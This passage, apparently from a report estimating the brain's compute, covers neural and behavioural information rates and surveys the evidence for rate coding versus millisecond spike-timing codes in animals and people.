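The figure from Martins and colleagues is about 55,000 times Christiano's. A factor of 2,400 comes from counting synapses instead of neurons, and another factor of 18 from using firing rates for cells under strong stimulation. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from the bits per spike, which neuroscientists have measured most carefully. The two values for bits per spike are this close partly by luck, since their agreement depends on the disputable figure of 3.5.

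When a neuron fires, all its synapses receive the same message, so adding up the bits at every synapse counts that message thousands of times. Martins and colleagues say in a footnote that their method may collect redundant information and that their total is an upper limit. Counting at every synapse is reasonable for their purpose, because each robot would have to report what it recorded. But Christiano's count is the right measure of how much information the brain's neurons send one another.

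However, neither count of bits includes the traffic a conventional computer needs to fetch synaptic strengths from memory. A brain stores the strength of a synapse at the synapse, where the spike arrives. A V100 stores its numbers in memory, away from the arithmetic units, and has to fetch each one before using it. At Carlsmith's 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second and one byte per strength, fetching the strengths would take 1e13 to 1e15 bytes per second, the full memory bandwidth of 10 to 1,000 V100s. (Running many copies of the model at once could let them share each fetch.) Christiano allows for more traffic over very short distances but doesn't estimate how much. When fetches are counted, the V100 no longer has ten times the brain's bandwidth, and the 10 to 1,000 chips would provide 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s, about what the standard formula gives.

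### Ten bits per second of behaviour

Researchers can also measure information in behaviour, the brain's output. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put this rate at about 10 bits per second without running new experiments. Zheng initially didn't believe the figure, so she searched through about a century of published studies, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

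As with neurons, the method is to count the different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, and take the logarithm. An expert typist enters 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it leaves the text unchanged. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

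To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister use competitions in which people first study something and later reproduce it.

| Task | Possible answers | Study time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube, solved blindfolded | 2^65 arrangements | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Order of a shuffled deck of cards | 2^226 orders | 12.7 seconds | 17.7 |
| Random binary digits | 2^1467 sequences | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

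Their survey also lists higher rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading English, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half a second. Ten bits per second is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The senses take in far more. A cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye have a capacity of about 1.6e9 bits per second. The optic nerve's 1 million axons can carry at most about 1e8 bits per second in total, at 50 spikes per second per axon and 2 bits per spike. Zheng and Meister divide a rounded input of 1e9 bits per second by a behavioural output of 10 bits per second and call the ratio, 1e8, the "sifting number". The input figure is a capacity, not a measured rate, and it treats the cones' signals as independent, although neighbouring cones usually receive similar light.

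The contrast also appears in flies. Zheng and Meister calculate a rate of 0.62 bits per second from published measurements of how a tethered fly twists in response to a moving scene. That is about a hundredth of the rate at which a single neuron, H1, transmits information about that kind of motion. The fly's rate may be higher in free flight, since the experiment recorded only one dimension of the fly's steering.

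Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because comfortable listening to English, at 160 words a minute, comes to only 13 bits per second. Photographic memory would break the limit, but there is little evidence that it exists. The most striking report, from 1970, described a woman who could mentally combine two dot patterns she had seen on different days, which would have required about 100 bits per second, but no supporting study has followed. Zheng and Meister also consider information that shapes the brain without reaching awareness. When kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, the wiring of their visual cortex changed. If their brains learned perfectly that edges lay within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they acquired log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

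Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a different objection in The New York Times (2024). He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, but said the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. If they were included, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate." He gave no number, but his point is sound because the rate depends on which differences the researcher counts. Measuring the exact force in each of a walker's muscles would give a higher rate than recording only where the walker went.

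### Few bits can take a lot of work

A brain with a small output can still do a lot of computing, because an information rate limits what a channel can transmit and doesn't limit the work needed to choose the message. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes about 5 bits, and a player who thinks for three minutes produces about 0.03 bits per second. Naming the move takes the same 5 bits whether a beginner picks it at random or a program chooses it after examining a billion positions.

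Christiano makes the same point about single neurons. In principle, a neuron's inputs could encode a long logical formula, and the neuron could determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies it. The answer is one bit, but finding it may take an enormous search. He doesn't think real neurons do anything like this, and he is very sceptical that one could recognise handwritten digits, but he bases his doubts on what neurons look like, not on how few bits they send. High traffic can also occur with little computation, as in an optical cable that transmits trillions of bits per second but does no arithmetic.

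So there is no general conversion rate between bits and FLOPs. Bostrom counted 5 bits per signal as 5 operations. In a table of earlier estimates, Martins and colleagues multiplied FLOP/s by 32 to get bits per second, which turned Kurzweil's 2e16 calculations per second into 6.4e17 bits per second. But 32 is the number of bits a computer uses to store a number in one common format, and it has nothing to do with how much information neurons transmit.

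Meister comes close to inferring that a brain region does little computation because it handles little information. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, he argues that the prefrontal cortex, which helps people make decisions, receives information that the rest of the brain has already reduced to about 10 bits per second. Combining this with memories and goals seems relatively simple to him, and computational models can do it with a few thousand neurons, so he sees no useful theory of why the region needs a billion. But as in the chess example, a good decision may require comparing many options that never appear in behaviour. Meister also suggests that the neurons may be needed to switch quickly between tasks, as when a driver's eyes jump between the mirrors and the speedometer and each glance requires a different 10 bits. Neither explanation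 has been quantified, and nobody has yet modelled how large a circuit the switching would take.

The sensory rate gives a weak lower limit on the brain's compute. Using every bit of a 1e9 bits per second input, at one operation per bit, would take 1e9 operations per second. This is a million times less than Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, and the limit fails if much of the input has no effect.

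### What the rates do constrain

The traffic estimates are most useful as requirements for hardware. AI Impacts points out that a computer simulating the brain's connections and firing would have to cross as many edges per second as the brain does, however little arithmetic each crossing takes. Long-distance traffic looks easy to supply if the simulation keeps connected neurons close together, as the brain mostly does, because Christiano's estimate of 1e9 bytes per second is a small fraction of what one V100 can exchange with its neighbours. If a neuron's targets were on a thousand different chips, the simulation would have to send each of its spikes a thousand times.

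Information rates also limit how precise the messages need to be. A neuron that sends 10 bits per second sends an average of 1 bit every 100 milliseconds. An artificial unit that updated ten times a second could match this rate with 1-bit outputs, whereas artificial networks often use 16 bits. Shorter messages use less bandwidth and allow simpler arithmetic, but they don't reduce the number of synaptic events, so the operation count in the standard formula stays the same.

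Noise in a neuron limits how exactly a model has to copy it. About half the entropy in the fly H1 neuron's responses to a repeated motion was noise. A model whose output differed from those responses no more than they differed from each other would detect motion as well as the neuron does, and compute spent on predicting the exact spikes of one trial would be wasted. But it is hard to know which variation is noise. Zheng and Meister warn that some of what experimenters once took for noise may be a reliable signal about something they can't control, such as an itch on a monkey's head. A model that discards this signal could pass every test with a repeated stimulus and still leave out part of what the neuron does.

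## Rate coding and the effect of one extra spike in rat cortex

One group of researchers tried to measure the noise in living rat cortex from the effect of one extra spike. They interpreted the result as evidence for rate coding, the hypothesis that neurons signal by how many spikes they fire in a time window, not by when each spike occurs. If they are right, a model could ignore exact spike times, and perhaps individual neurons too, which might lower the estimate of the brain's compute.

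### Twenty-eight spikes from one

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, studied the barrel cortex of anaesthetised rats, the region that processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. Nobody can record from all of a neuron's targets at once in a living animal, so the estimate combines how much one small input raises a cell's chance of firing with how many targets a neuron has. For a neuron with 1,000 targets, 28 extra spikes mean that each target has a 2.8% chance of firing an extra spike. The group also ran network simulations, for which they modified an earlier model to add and detect spikes, according to ModelDB, a public archive of neuroscience models.

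Each of the 28 extra spikes can cause more. If each caused another 28, the next round would contain 784 extra spikes and the one after it about 22,000. The real spread must be smaller, because neighbouring neurons share many targets. Total activity doesn't grow out of control either, since inhibitory neurons also fire extra spikes and stop other cells from firing. But within a few rounds, the original extra spike has changed which neurons fire and when.

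A neuron receives these altered patterns as fluctuations in its membrane voltage. London and colleagues put this noise at a few millivolts, a sizeable part of the roughly 15 millivolts that separate a resting neuron from its threshold. The argument for rate coding then runs as follows:

1. Stray and missing spikes are common in the brain, if only because synapses fail at random.
2. The cortex amplifies each of them, so the same stimulus never produces exactly the same pattern of spikes twice.
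3. The differences have nothing to do with the stimulus, so a neuron that responded to the exact pattern would respond largely to noise.
4. Averaging reduces noise. A reliable code therefore has to use the number of spikes over a period of time, or across many cells.

The paper's title uses "implies" for the noise but only "suggests" for rate coding. That caution is justified because step 3 doesn't hold if the input is strong and sudden enough. If a neuron's voltage climbs towards threshold by 1 millivolt per millisecond, 3 millivolts of noise can shift its spike by about 3 milliseconds. If many cells fire together and drive the voltage up by 10 millivolts per millisecond, the same noise can shift the spike by only about 0.3 milliseconds. Exact timing could therefore survive in a noisy cortex if neurons often receive synchronised input.

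The rats were also anaesthetised. Under anaesthesia, cortical neurons tend to alternate between higher and lower voltage, and a small input has more effect on a cell that is already close to threshold. An estimate from one sensory area under these conditions may not apply to an alert animal or to the rest of the cortex.

### One changed spike in a simulated cortex

Simulations allow a cleaner version of the experiment, because a researcher can run the same network twice with one spike changed. Izhikevich (2009), in *Large scale model of the human brain*, describes such a test in a model of one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses that he had built with the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. When he removed all noise and changed one spike out of millions, the whole network reorganised its firing within half a second.

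The model had fewer than 500 synapses per neuron, while real neurons have 1,000 to 10,000. With so few inputs, each probably has to be stronger to keep the network active, which could exaggerate the effect of a single spike. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) warn that cutting the number of synapses is likely to change how correlated the neurons' activity is. Their own model has about 12,000 synapses per neuron.

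Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used a much more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the circuit's state and resumed the simulation from it twice, with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as they would ever get.

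They then fixed the random numbers, so that the model would repeat itself exactly, and added one spike to one neuron. The runs with and without the extra spike still diverged completely, though more slowly. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect. To check that the network caused the divergence, they replayed recorded spikes to each neuron separately, so that no neuron could influence another. An extra spike then caused only a small, brief disturbance.

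This supports steps 1 and 2 of the argument. But when Nolte and colleagues gave the circuit a weak input from the thalamus, the input temporarily overrode the chaos, and the neurons spiked reliably to the millisecond. In this model, the same circuit can be extremely sensitive to one spike and still produce precisely timed spikes. So the sensitivity that London and colleagues found doesn't rule out a spike-timing code just after a stimulus, when it would be most useful.

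### Variability from trial to trial

An older argument for rate coding is that spike timing is too unreliable to carry the signal, so only the average rate can. Michael Shadlen and William Newsome (1998) repeatedly presented the same stimulus while recording from a neuron in a motion-sensitive area of the visual cortex. Both the timing and the number of spikes varied between trials. The variation resembled a Poisson process, in which spikes occur at random around an average rate and the variance of the count equals its mean. A neuron that fires 10 spikes on average would often fire 7 or 13.

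Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, considers this perhaps the most common argument against theories based on spike timing, and possibly the least relevant. He points out that irregular intervals between spikes are not evidence against these theories by themselves. The distribution of intervals in the cortex is close to the one with the highest entropy for a given firing rate, which is the distribution a neuron would produce if it packed as much information as possible into the timing of its spikes.

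Differences between trials are better evidence, but Brette argues that they may reflect the state of the brain, which the experimenter has not measured. The animal's attention, memory and expectations change between trials of the same stimulus. In one study he cites, researchers predicted much of the variation in a visual neuron's response from the activity of other neurons on the same trial. This shows that neurons share the variation but not that it is useful, since a large group of cells can share a meaningless fluctuation. Brette thinks some of it is useful because spontaneous activity has structure and earlier stimuli influence it.

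He also cites experiments on neurons in brain slices, where the same fluctuating current produces spikes at the same times, to the millisecond, on each repeat. Individual neurons therefore seem to add little noise. Nolte and colleagues object that injecting current through an electrode bypasses the synapses. They estimate that, in a living brain, a spike releases neurotransmitter only about 10% of the time at a synapse between two large neurons in the cortex's fifth layer.

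Their simulations do give Brette some support on another point. Although the voltages in their circuit diverged within milliseconds, the spike counts of most neurons varied far less than in a Poisson process. They predict that a local circuit doesn't generate the Poisson-like variability that Shadlen and Newsome described. If so, much of it must come from outside the circuit, for example from other brain areas or the animal's behaviour.

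An experiment on awake animals points the same way. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the barrel cortex of mice that were using their whiskers to touch objects, and kept track of the whisker movements. More than 70% of the spikes came within brief periods, on the scale of milliseconds, after a touch began. The number of spikes varied less than in a Poisson process and often reached the theoretical minimum. (There is a minimum because a neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike. If it averages half a spike per touch, the steadiest it can be is to fire once on half of the touches, which gives a variance of 0.25, against 0.5 for a Poisson process.)

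These mice were awake and the researchers knew when each touch happened, so less of the variation went unexplained. The result is serious evidence against treating variability in the cortex as mostly noise. But layer 4 is where signals from the thalamus arrive, and other layers and areas may be noisier.

### Chaos is not randomness

Brette argues that even if he is wrong about the state of the brain, and one extra spike does make the later pattern unpredictable, rate coding still doesn't follow. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly, but the system follows exact rules at every moment. Nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, yet a rapid fall in air pressure often means rain soon. Similarly, a group of neurons could produce a precise sequence of spikes at an unpredictable time, and other neurons could recognise the sequence whenever it occurred.

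Most theories of spike timing depend only on the order or synchrony of spikes across neurons, within a few tens of milliseconds. Variability across trials is evidence only against theories that require a neuron to fire at the same moment after each stimulus.

Spikes can also vary when several patterns would work equally well. Suppose two neurons have the same effect on their targets, and exactly one of them should fire at a given moment. Which one fires varies from trial to trial, perhaps because of a tiny difference in voltage. An experimenter who records from only one of them sees spikes that look random, although the pair is coordinating its firing exactly.

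Models show that a network can use coordinated spikes and still tolerate stray ones, a possibility that the inference from the extra-spike experiment leaves out. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a network whose output neurons fire according to a deterministic rule. Their spike trains still looked like independent Poisson processes, and no two neurons had a correlation above 0.001. In the model of *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, weak noise moved the spikes noticeably but hardly changed how accurately the network represented its input. Noise 30 times as strong scrambled the spike pattern but increased the errors only modestly.

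### Whether averages can replace spikes

A compute estimate depends on whether a model that tracks only firing rates would behave like the brain. Brette compares such a model to a description of a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of the motion of each molecule. The simpler description works for a gas because all the molecules play the same role, but neurons play different roles because experience shapes their connections.

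Brette also has a more technical objection, which grew out of a 1990s dispute. William Softky and Christof Koch noted that a cortical neuron adds up about 10,000 inputs. If the inputs are random and independent, their sum should be nearly constant and the neuron should fire regularly, but real neurons fire irregularly. Softky and Koch concluded that neurons detect coincidences between inputs with millisecond precision. Shadlen and Newsome replied that a neuron could simply add its inputs and still fire irregularly if excitation and inhibition almost cancel. The average voltage then stays below threshold, and the neuron fires only when a random fluctuation pushes the voltage above it.

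Recordings don't entirely fit this reply. According to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, Shadlen and Newsome's model predicts small, symmetrical fluctuations in voltage, while recordings from living animals show quiet periods broken by large, brief jumps. One would expect such jumps if groups of neurons fire together.

Brette accepts that neurons can work as Shadlen and Newsome proposed, but argues that this makes them very sensitive to correlations between their inputs. If a neuron has N inputs, each with a variance of 1 and an average correlation of c with each of the others, the variance of the sum is about

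N + c × N²

With 10,000 inputs, a pairwise correlation of only 0.0001 adds as much variance to the summed input as the inputs' individual variances do, which doubles the total. Because this neuron fires only on fluctuations in its input, its firing rate changes too. Experimenters would usually call such a correlation zero, because measuring it would take extremely long recordings. A model that included every neuron's rate but not these correlations could therefore get the next neuron's rate wrong.

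Theorists have derived accurate rate models for some simulated networks, but they had to assume sparse, random connections and a lot of independent noise in each neuron. The models' predictions get worse as connections become denser. Brette says that neither assumption holds in real brains, where neurons can have dense local connections and form clusters. He concludes that the rate-based view is convenient for scientists but has virtually no evidence behind it.

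That conclusion is too strong. Brette's arguments show that nobody has derived rate coding from the known properties of neurons, but not that the brain depends on spike timing in most of what it does. Some brain implants work by counting spikes in windows of 20 or 100 milliseconds, so rates carry enough information to be useful. Brette would answer that blood oxygen levels also vary with what an animal sees, and nobody thinks the brain computes with them. Carlsmith found it hard to make the argument from variability rigorous but still thought it plausible. He guesses that spike rates are sufficient in many contexts, though not all.

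### How many neurons the cortex averages over

Rate coding relies on counting spikes, and cortical neurons may fire only once a second or less. For a Poisson process, estimating a rate to within about 10% takes 100 spikes. One neuron firing once a second would need 100 seconds to produce them, but people recognise objects in half a second. A group of 1,000 such neurons carrying the same signal would need a tenth of a second. Fast rate coding in the cortex therefore has to average over cells more than over time.

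Averaging also has diminishing returns if the neurons share noise. By the formula above, 1,000 neurons with an average correlation of 0.01 are only as good as 91 independent ones. A brain that used 1,000 neurons for one signal might gain little from the last 900, which is a reason to doubt that groups of interchangeable neurons are very large. Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding performance of cortical neurons*, found that the accuracy of a population also depends on the size of the cells and on how long fluctuations in the background noise last.

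Experiments have also tested whether animals notice when a few cortical neurons are stimulated. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites an experiment by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht in which rodents could detect a rapid train of spikes triggered in a single neuron of the barrel cortex. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues used light to activate small groups of neurons in the barrel cortex of mice. The mice began to notice at about 14 neurons.

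The results suggest that small numbers of neurons can matter, in line with the amplification that London and colleagues reported. If the cortex could respond only to the average of thousands of cells, one cell or 14 should have been too few to have a noticeable effect. But neither experiment tested a single added spike. A rapid train of spikes is a large increase in one neuron's firing rate, so its effect on behaviour is compatible with rate coding.

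### What rate coding does to the compute figure

Rate coding could reduce the compute needed to model the brain, because one rate summarises several spikes. Artificial networks use two FLOPs for each rate they receive, so Carlsmith reasons that rate coding would take less than two FLOPs per synaptic event. The figure falls below one FLOP per event only if the time window for each rate contains more than two spikes.

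At the low firing rates Carlsmith assumes, that is a long window. A neuron that fires once a second needs more than two seconds to produce more than two spikes, and one that fires once every ten seconds needs more than 20. If a model updated quickly enough to match human reactions, most of its updates would be for synapses where no spike had arrived. Ten updates a second, at two FLOPs for each of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, would take 2e15 to 2e16 FLOP/s, more than the 1e13 to 1e15 that comes from counting one FLOP per event.

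The savings come from replacing groups of neurons with single units. The table assumes that a unit has as many connections to other units as a neuron has synapses, and that it still updates ten times a second.

| Model | Connections | FLOP/s | FLOPs per synaptic event in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FLOP for each synaptic event | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e13 to 1e15 | 1 |
| A rate for every neuron | 1e14 to 1e15 | 2e15 to 2e16 | 20 to 200 |
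| A rate for every 100 neurons | 1e12 to 1e13 | 2e13 to 2e14 | 0.2 to 2 |
| A rate for every 1,000 neurons | 1e11 to 1e12 | 2e12 to 2e13 | 0.02 to 0.2 |

With these inputs, the figure falls below 1e13 FLOP/s only if each unit replaces at least 200 neurons, or at least 2,000 at the upper synapse count. The assumption about connections is also generous, because the model replaces the 1 million to 10 million synapses of a thousand neurons with only 1,000 to 10,000 connections. The savings would be smaller if the discarded detail matters.

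The main evidence for groups this large is that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons seems to reflect only about ten independent variables, a figure Carlsmith takes from Wärnberg and Kumar (2017). For 3,000 neurons, that is one variable per 300, and a rate model with one unit per 300 neurons would need 7e12 to 7e13 FLOP/s.

Markus Meister suggested to Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable because single neurons are too noisy to do so reliably. A digital computer has no such noise and could store the variable once. Carlsmith thought the compute needed might be much smaller than his main range implies, and wrote that this question would be at the top of his list if he had more time.

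But a recording with only ten dimensions could still be the result of a long calculation, just as a chess move takes few bits to name. A network may also use ten dimensions in one task and ten different ones in another, and a model of the whole brain would need all of them. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain as populations of neurons would take 1e15 FLOP/s, at least a hundred times the compute in the last row of the table at the lower synapse count. Modelling populations takes little compute only if the populations are large and the connections between them are few.

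## Temporal coding and spikes timed to the millisecond

Temporal coding is the hypothesis that the exact times or patterns of spikes carry information beyond their number. This requires neurons to time their spikes reliably. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested that reliability in slices of rat cortex. They blocked synaptic receptors with drugs, so that a cell received almost no input except the current from their electrode, and then injected the same 0.9-second current many times.

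When the current was constant, a cell fired nearly the same number of spikes on every trial but at different times. The timing of the first spike varied by only about 0.6 milliseconds from trial to trial, but the timing of the last varied by about 31. The researchers then added rapid random fluctuations to the current, the same on every trial. In the best recordings from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes then fell into clusters whose timing varied by less than 1 millisecond, from the beginning of the trial to the end.

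Spike timing is less precise under a constant current for two reasons. The voltage rises slowly to threshold after each spike, so a small disturbance can shift the crossing time by a lot. The next interval then starts from the shifted spike, so the errors add up. If each interval varies independently by 9 milliseconds, the thirteenth spike varies by 9 × √12, or about 31 milliseconds, relative to the first. A fluctuating current has steep upswings that push the voltage through threshold quickly, which leaves little time for noise to shift the spike. The upswings also keep errors from accumulating, because each one usually triggers a spike at the same moment regardless of earlier shifts.

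The rest of the data fit this explanation. Spikes were more reliable when the current fluctuated more widely, and less precise when it fluctuated more slowly. On average, the current rose most steeply 5 to 10 milliseconds before a spike. After a change in current, the membrane voltage took about 30 milliseconds to cover 63% of the distance to its new level, which is much longer than the variation in spike timing. A slow membrane therefore doesn't prevent a neuron from firing precise spikes.

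Mainen and Sejnowski calculated that an upswing of this size corresponds to about 10 ordinary synaptic inputs arriving within 10 milliseconds. A neuron with 10,000 inputs, each firing at random once a second on average, receives about 100 every 10 milliseconds, and chance typically adds or removes about 10. A random fluctuation could therefore trigger a spike as precisely as a meaningful one. Mainen and Sejnowski had isolated one step in the signalling process and had not tested whether synapses are reliable, and they wrote that their result does not prove that the timing matters to the animal.

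### Reproducible, informative and used

Arguments about temporal coding often run together three claims:

- **Spikes are reproducible.** The same input makes a neuron fire at the same times.
- **Timing carries information.** Someone who knows when the spikes occurred can tell more about the stimulus or the movement than someone who knows only how many there were.
- **The animal uses the information.** If the timing changes and the number of spikes stays the same, something changes in other neurons, in the muscles or in behaviour.

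A neuron that fired the same precise pattern in response to every stimulus would be perfectly reproducible but carry no information about the stimulus. Even when spike timing does carry information, the brain may not use it. The noise of a computer's fan, for example, varies with the program that is running but has no effect on the program's results.

The slice experiment shows only that spike timing can be reproducible. The direct method, which Strong and colleagues applied to the fly's H1 neuron, measures how much information the spikes carry. Testing whether the brain uses spike timing is harder, because the experimenter has to change the timing without changing the number of spikes and then look for an effect.

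### The flight muscles of a hawkmoth

Muscles are good for studying spike timing because the force they produce is easy to measure. Putney, Conn and Sponberg (2019), in *Precise timing is ubiquitous, consistent, and coordinated*, recorded nearly every spike that drives a hawkmoth's ten main flight muscles. One or a few motor neurons control each muscle, and each spike in a neuron produces a matching one in the muscle, so an electrode in the muscle can record the nervous system's commands.

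They tethered seven moths to a force sensor and let them track a robotic flower that swung from side to side once a second. Each moth supplied about 1,950 wing strokes on average, and a stroke lasted about 45 milliseconds. For every stroke, the researchers recorded how many spikes each muscle fired, when each came relative to the start of the stroke, and how the moth's turning force varied. They summarised the force with two numbers that captured 78% of its variation, and split the information as follows:

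information in the spikes = information in their number + information in their timing, given the number

The last term is the information that spike times add once the spike count is known. It came to between 0.6 and 1 bit per stroke, depending on the muscle, while the spike count carried between 0 and 0.4 bits. Timing made up 75% of the information in the eight muscles that can fire more than once a stroke, and this share hardly differed between muscles that do very different jobs. The other two muscles, which power the downstroke, fire once per stroke, so their spike count can't carry any information.

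The muscles also coordinated mainly through spike timing. Any two muscles carried some of the same information about the turn, averaging 0.56 bits per stroke in the timing of spikes but only 0.02 bits in their number. All ten muscles together carried between 1.9 and 9.5 bits per stroke, or 46 to 237 bits per second. That is more than the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, partly because Putney and colleagues measured the force within every stroke and not just the moth's choice of direction.

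Putney and colleagues calculated the entropy of the spike count to check whether timing carried more information only because a muscle that fires a few spikes per stroke can't convey much through their number. In the eight muscles where the count varied, its entropy was at least as large as all the information the muscle carried, so a noiseless count could have carried all of it. But in two of the four types of muscle the margin was close to zero, and even a little noise would have made the count insufficient.

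*An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* estimated the spike timing precision of the same ten muscles at between 0.8 and 2.0 milliseconds. Putney and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which moving single spikes in a downstroke muscle by up to 4 milliseconds changed the muscle's power output from nothing to twice the normal amount and made the moth turn.

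This is strong evidence for all three claims, but it is a special case. Timing matters mechanically in flight because a wing muscle that pulls a few milliseconds late acts on a wing that has already moved. That reason doesn't apply to neurons in the cortex.

### A songbird's breathing

Each breath of a Bengalese finch lasts 400 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a single millisecond would not obviously matter. Srivastava, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Motor control by precisely timed spike patterns*, recorded spikes in the muscles the bird uses to exhale while measuring the pressure in its air sacs. They looked for groups of three spikes in which the first and last were 20 milliseconds apart and the middle one came either 10 or 12 milliseconds after the first, so the two patterns differed only in the timing of the middle spike.

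Average pressure after the two patterns differed in all six birds with enough data. The effect was small: in one bird, the difference between the averages was about a tenth of the normal variation, so guessing the pattern from a single measurement would be right about 52% of the time. The researchers could detect it because this bird produced about 24,000 examples of one pattern and 12,000 of the other. A small effect is expected, since they recorded the muscle fibres of a single motor neuron and many such units drive each breath.

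To control the timing themselves, they then removed bundles of muscle fibres and stimulated them with the two patterns, which produced different forces. They also stimulated the breathing muscles of six anaesthetised birds, and the two patterns produced different pressures. Finally, they moved the middle pulse through nine positions, from 2 to 18 milliseconds after the first, and the pressures differed significantly for all 36 possible pairs of patterns.

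The likely reason is that two spikes less than about 20 milliseconds apart produce more than twice the force of one, and the effect grows as the gap shrinks. A short gap followed by a long one therefore produces a different force from two equal gaps. The muscle responds to the pattern directly, so no neuron has to detect it. *Millisecond-scale motor encoding in a cortical vocal area* (2014), a study of the songbird brain, argues more generally that the mechanics of the body can turn small differences in spike timing into differences in behaviour. It also suggests that timing may matter even more in some motor systems than in the senses, where spike patterns at millisecond resolution often carry about twice as much information as the firing rate alone.

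The songbird experiment is good evidence that spike timing affects slow behaviour as well as fast. It is much weaker evidence about the brain's internal signals, because a neuron that receives a precisely timed spike may not respond to it the way a muscle does.

### Microseconds in owls and bats

Some animals locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. If the ears are 5 centimetres apart, a sound from directly to one side reaches the far ear about 150 microseconds late, which is much less than the duration of a spike. Moving the source from straight ahead to 3 degrees off centre changes the difference by only about 8 microseconds, which an owl would have to detect to tell those two directions apart by timing alone. Carlsmith cites sound localization in barn owls as one of the cases where neurons fairly clearly use timing finer than a millisecond.

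An animal can detect timing differences of a few microseconds even if none of its neurons is that accurate. Echolocating bats, for example, can tell apart sounds whose timing differs by microseconds. In *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision*, Luo, Macias and colleagues (2018) combined recordings from a bat's midbrain with a mathematical model. They found that the precision comes from many neurons firing together and improves as more of them do. Averaging could produce this precision. If 10,000 neurons respond to a sound and each is off by a random 100 microseconds, their average is off by only about 1 microsecond.

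These specialised circuits below the cortex show that a nervous system can use extremely fine timing where an animal needs it, but not that the rest of the brain does.

### Sound and vision in the thalamus and cortex

*Millisecond encoding precision of auditory cortex neurons* (2010) describes recordings from the auditory cortex of alert primates listening to random tones and natural sounds. Spike times carried significantly less information about the sound when they were recorded more coarsely than to within a few milliseconds. The loss was greater for the random tones, which changed faster than the natural sounds.

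Most of the finely timed information came from firing rates that rose and fell quickly. More complicated relationships between spike times added almost nothing. One could therefore call this a very fast rate code instead of a temporal code, and part of the dispute between the two camps is about the name. The name makes little difference to a model of the brain, because at one spike per second a window of a few milliseconds almost never contains more than one spike, so counting the spikes in each window amounts to recording when each one occurred.

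Spike precision depends on the speed of the stimulus, so quoting precision in milliseconds alone can be misleading. Butts and colleagues (2007) compared precision with stimulus speed in the visual part of the thalamus. They worked out how each neuron filters the image it receives, which gave them a time-varying signal whose speed they could compare directly with that of the neuron's response. *Brain's timing linked with timescales of the natural visual world* (2007), Harvard's announcement of the work, reports that the neurons encode natural events rapidly and precisely even though the events are slower.

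Precisely timed spikes can describe even a slow change more accurately. Suppose the brightness of a patch rises steadily by 10% over 100 milliseconds, and a neuron fires when the brightness reaches a certain level. If the spike is 10 milliseconds late, the brightness has risen by another 1%. Halving the timing error would halve the error in brightness.

Desbordes, Jin and colleagues (2008) recorded several cells of the visual thalamus at once while showing natural movies, and found that spike timing was precise to about 10 milliseconds, both within a cell and between cells. A simulation that only had to preserve this precision would need a tenth as many time steps as one that ran in 1-millisecond steps.

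All of this evidence concerns the information in spike timing. The best evidence that a mammal's cortex can also use fine timing comes from Yang, DeWeese and colleagues (2008), in *Millisecond-scale differences in neural activity in auditory cortex can drive decisions*. They implanted pairs of electrodes in the auditory cortex of rats and stimulated neurons directly. The rats could base decisions on differences in stimulation timing as short as 3 milliseconds.

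This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the cortex only averages spikes over tens of milliseconds. But an electrode usually makes many neighbouring neurons fire almost simultaneously, and ordinary sounds may never produce such a clean signal. The experiment shows that rats can use millisecond differences, but not how often they do.

### Recordings from people

Some patients, many with epilepsy, have electrodes implanted in their brains for clinical reasons, and some of these electrodes can record single neurons. Recent work with these recordings is mostly about the order in which neurons fire.

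*Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024) describes patients who viewed images in a complicated sequence. Neurons in and around the hippocampus gradually changed their activity to reflect which images tended to follow which, though the patients weren't specifically told to learn this. The neurons also replayed parts of the sequence at a faster speed, and the replay was correlated with how well the sequence had been learned. The correlation suggests, but does not establish, that the order of firing does something useful.

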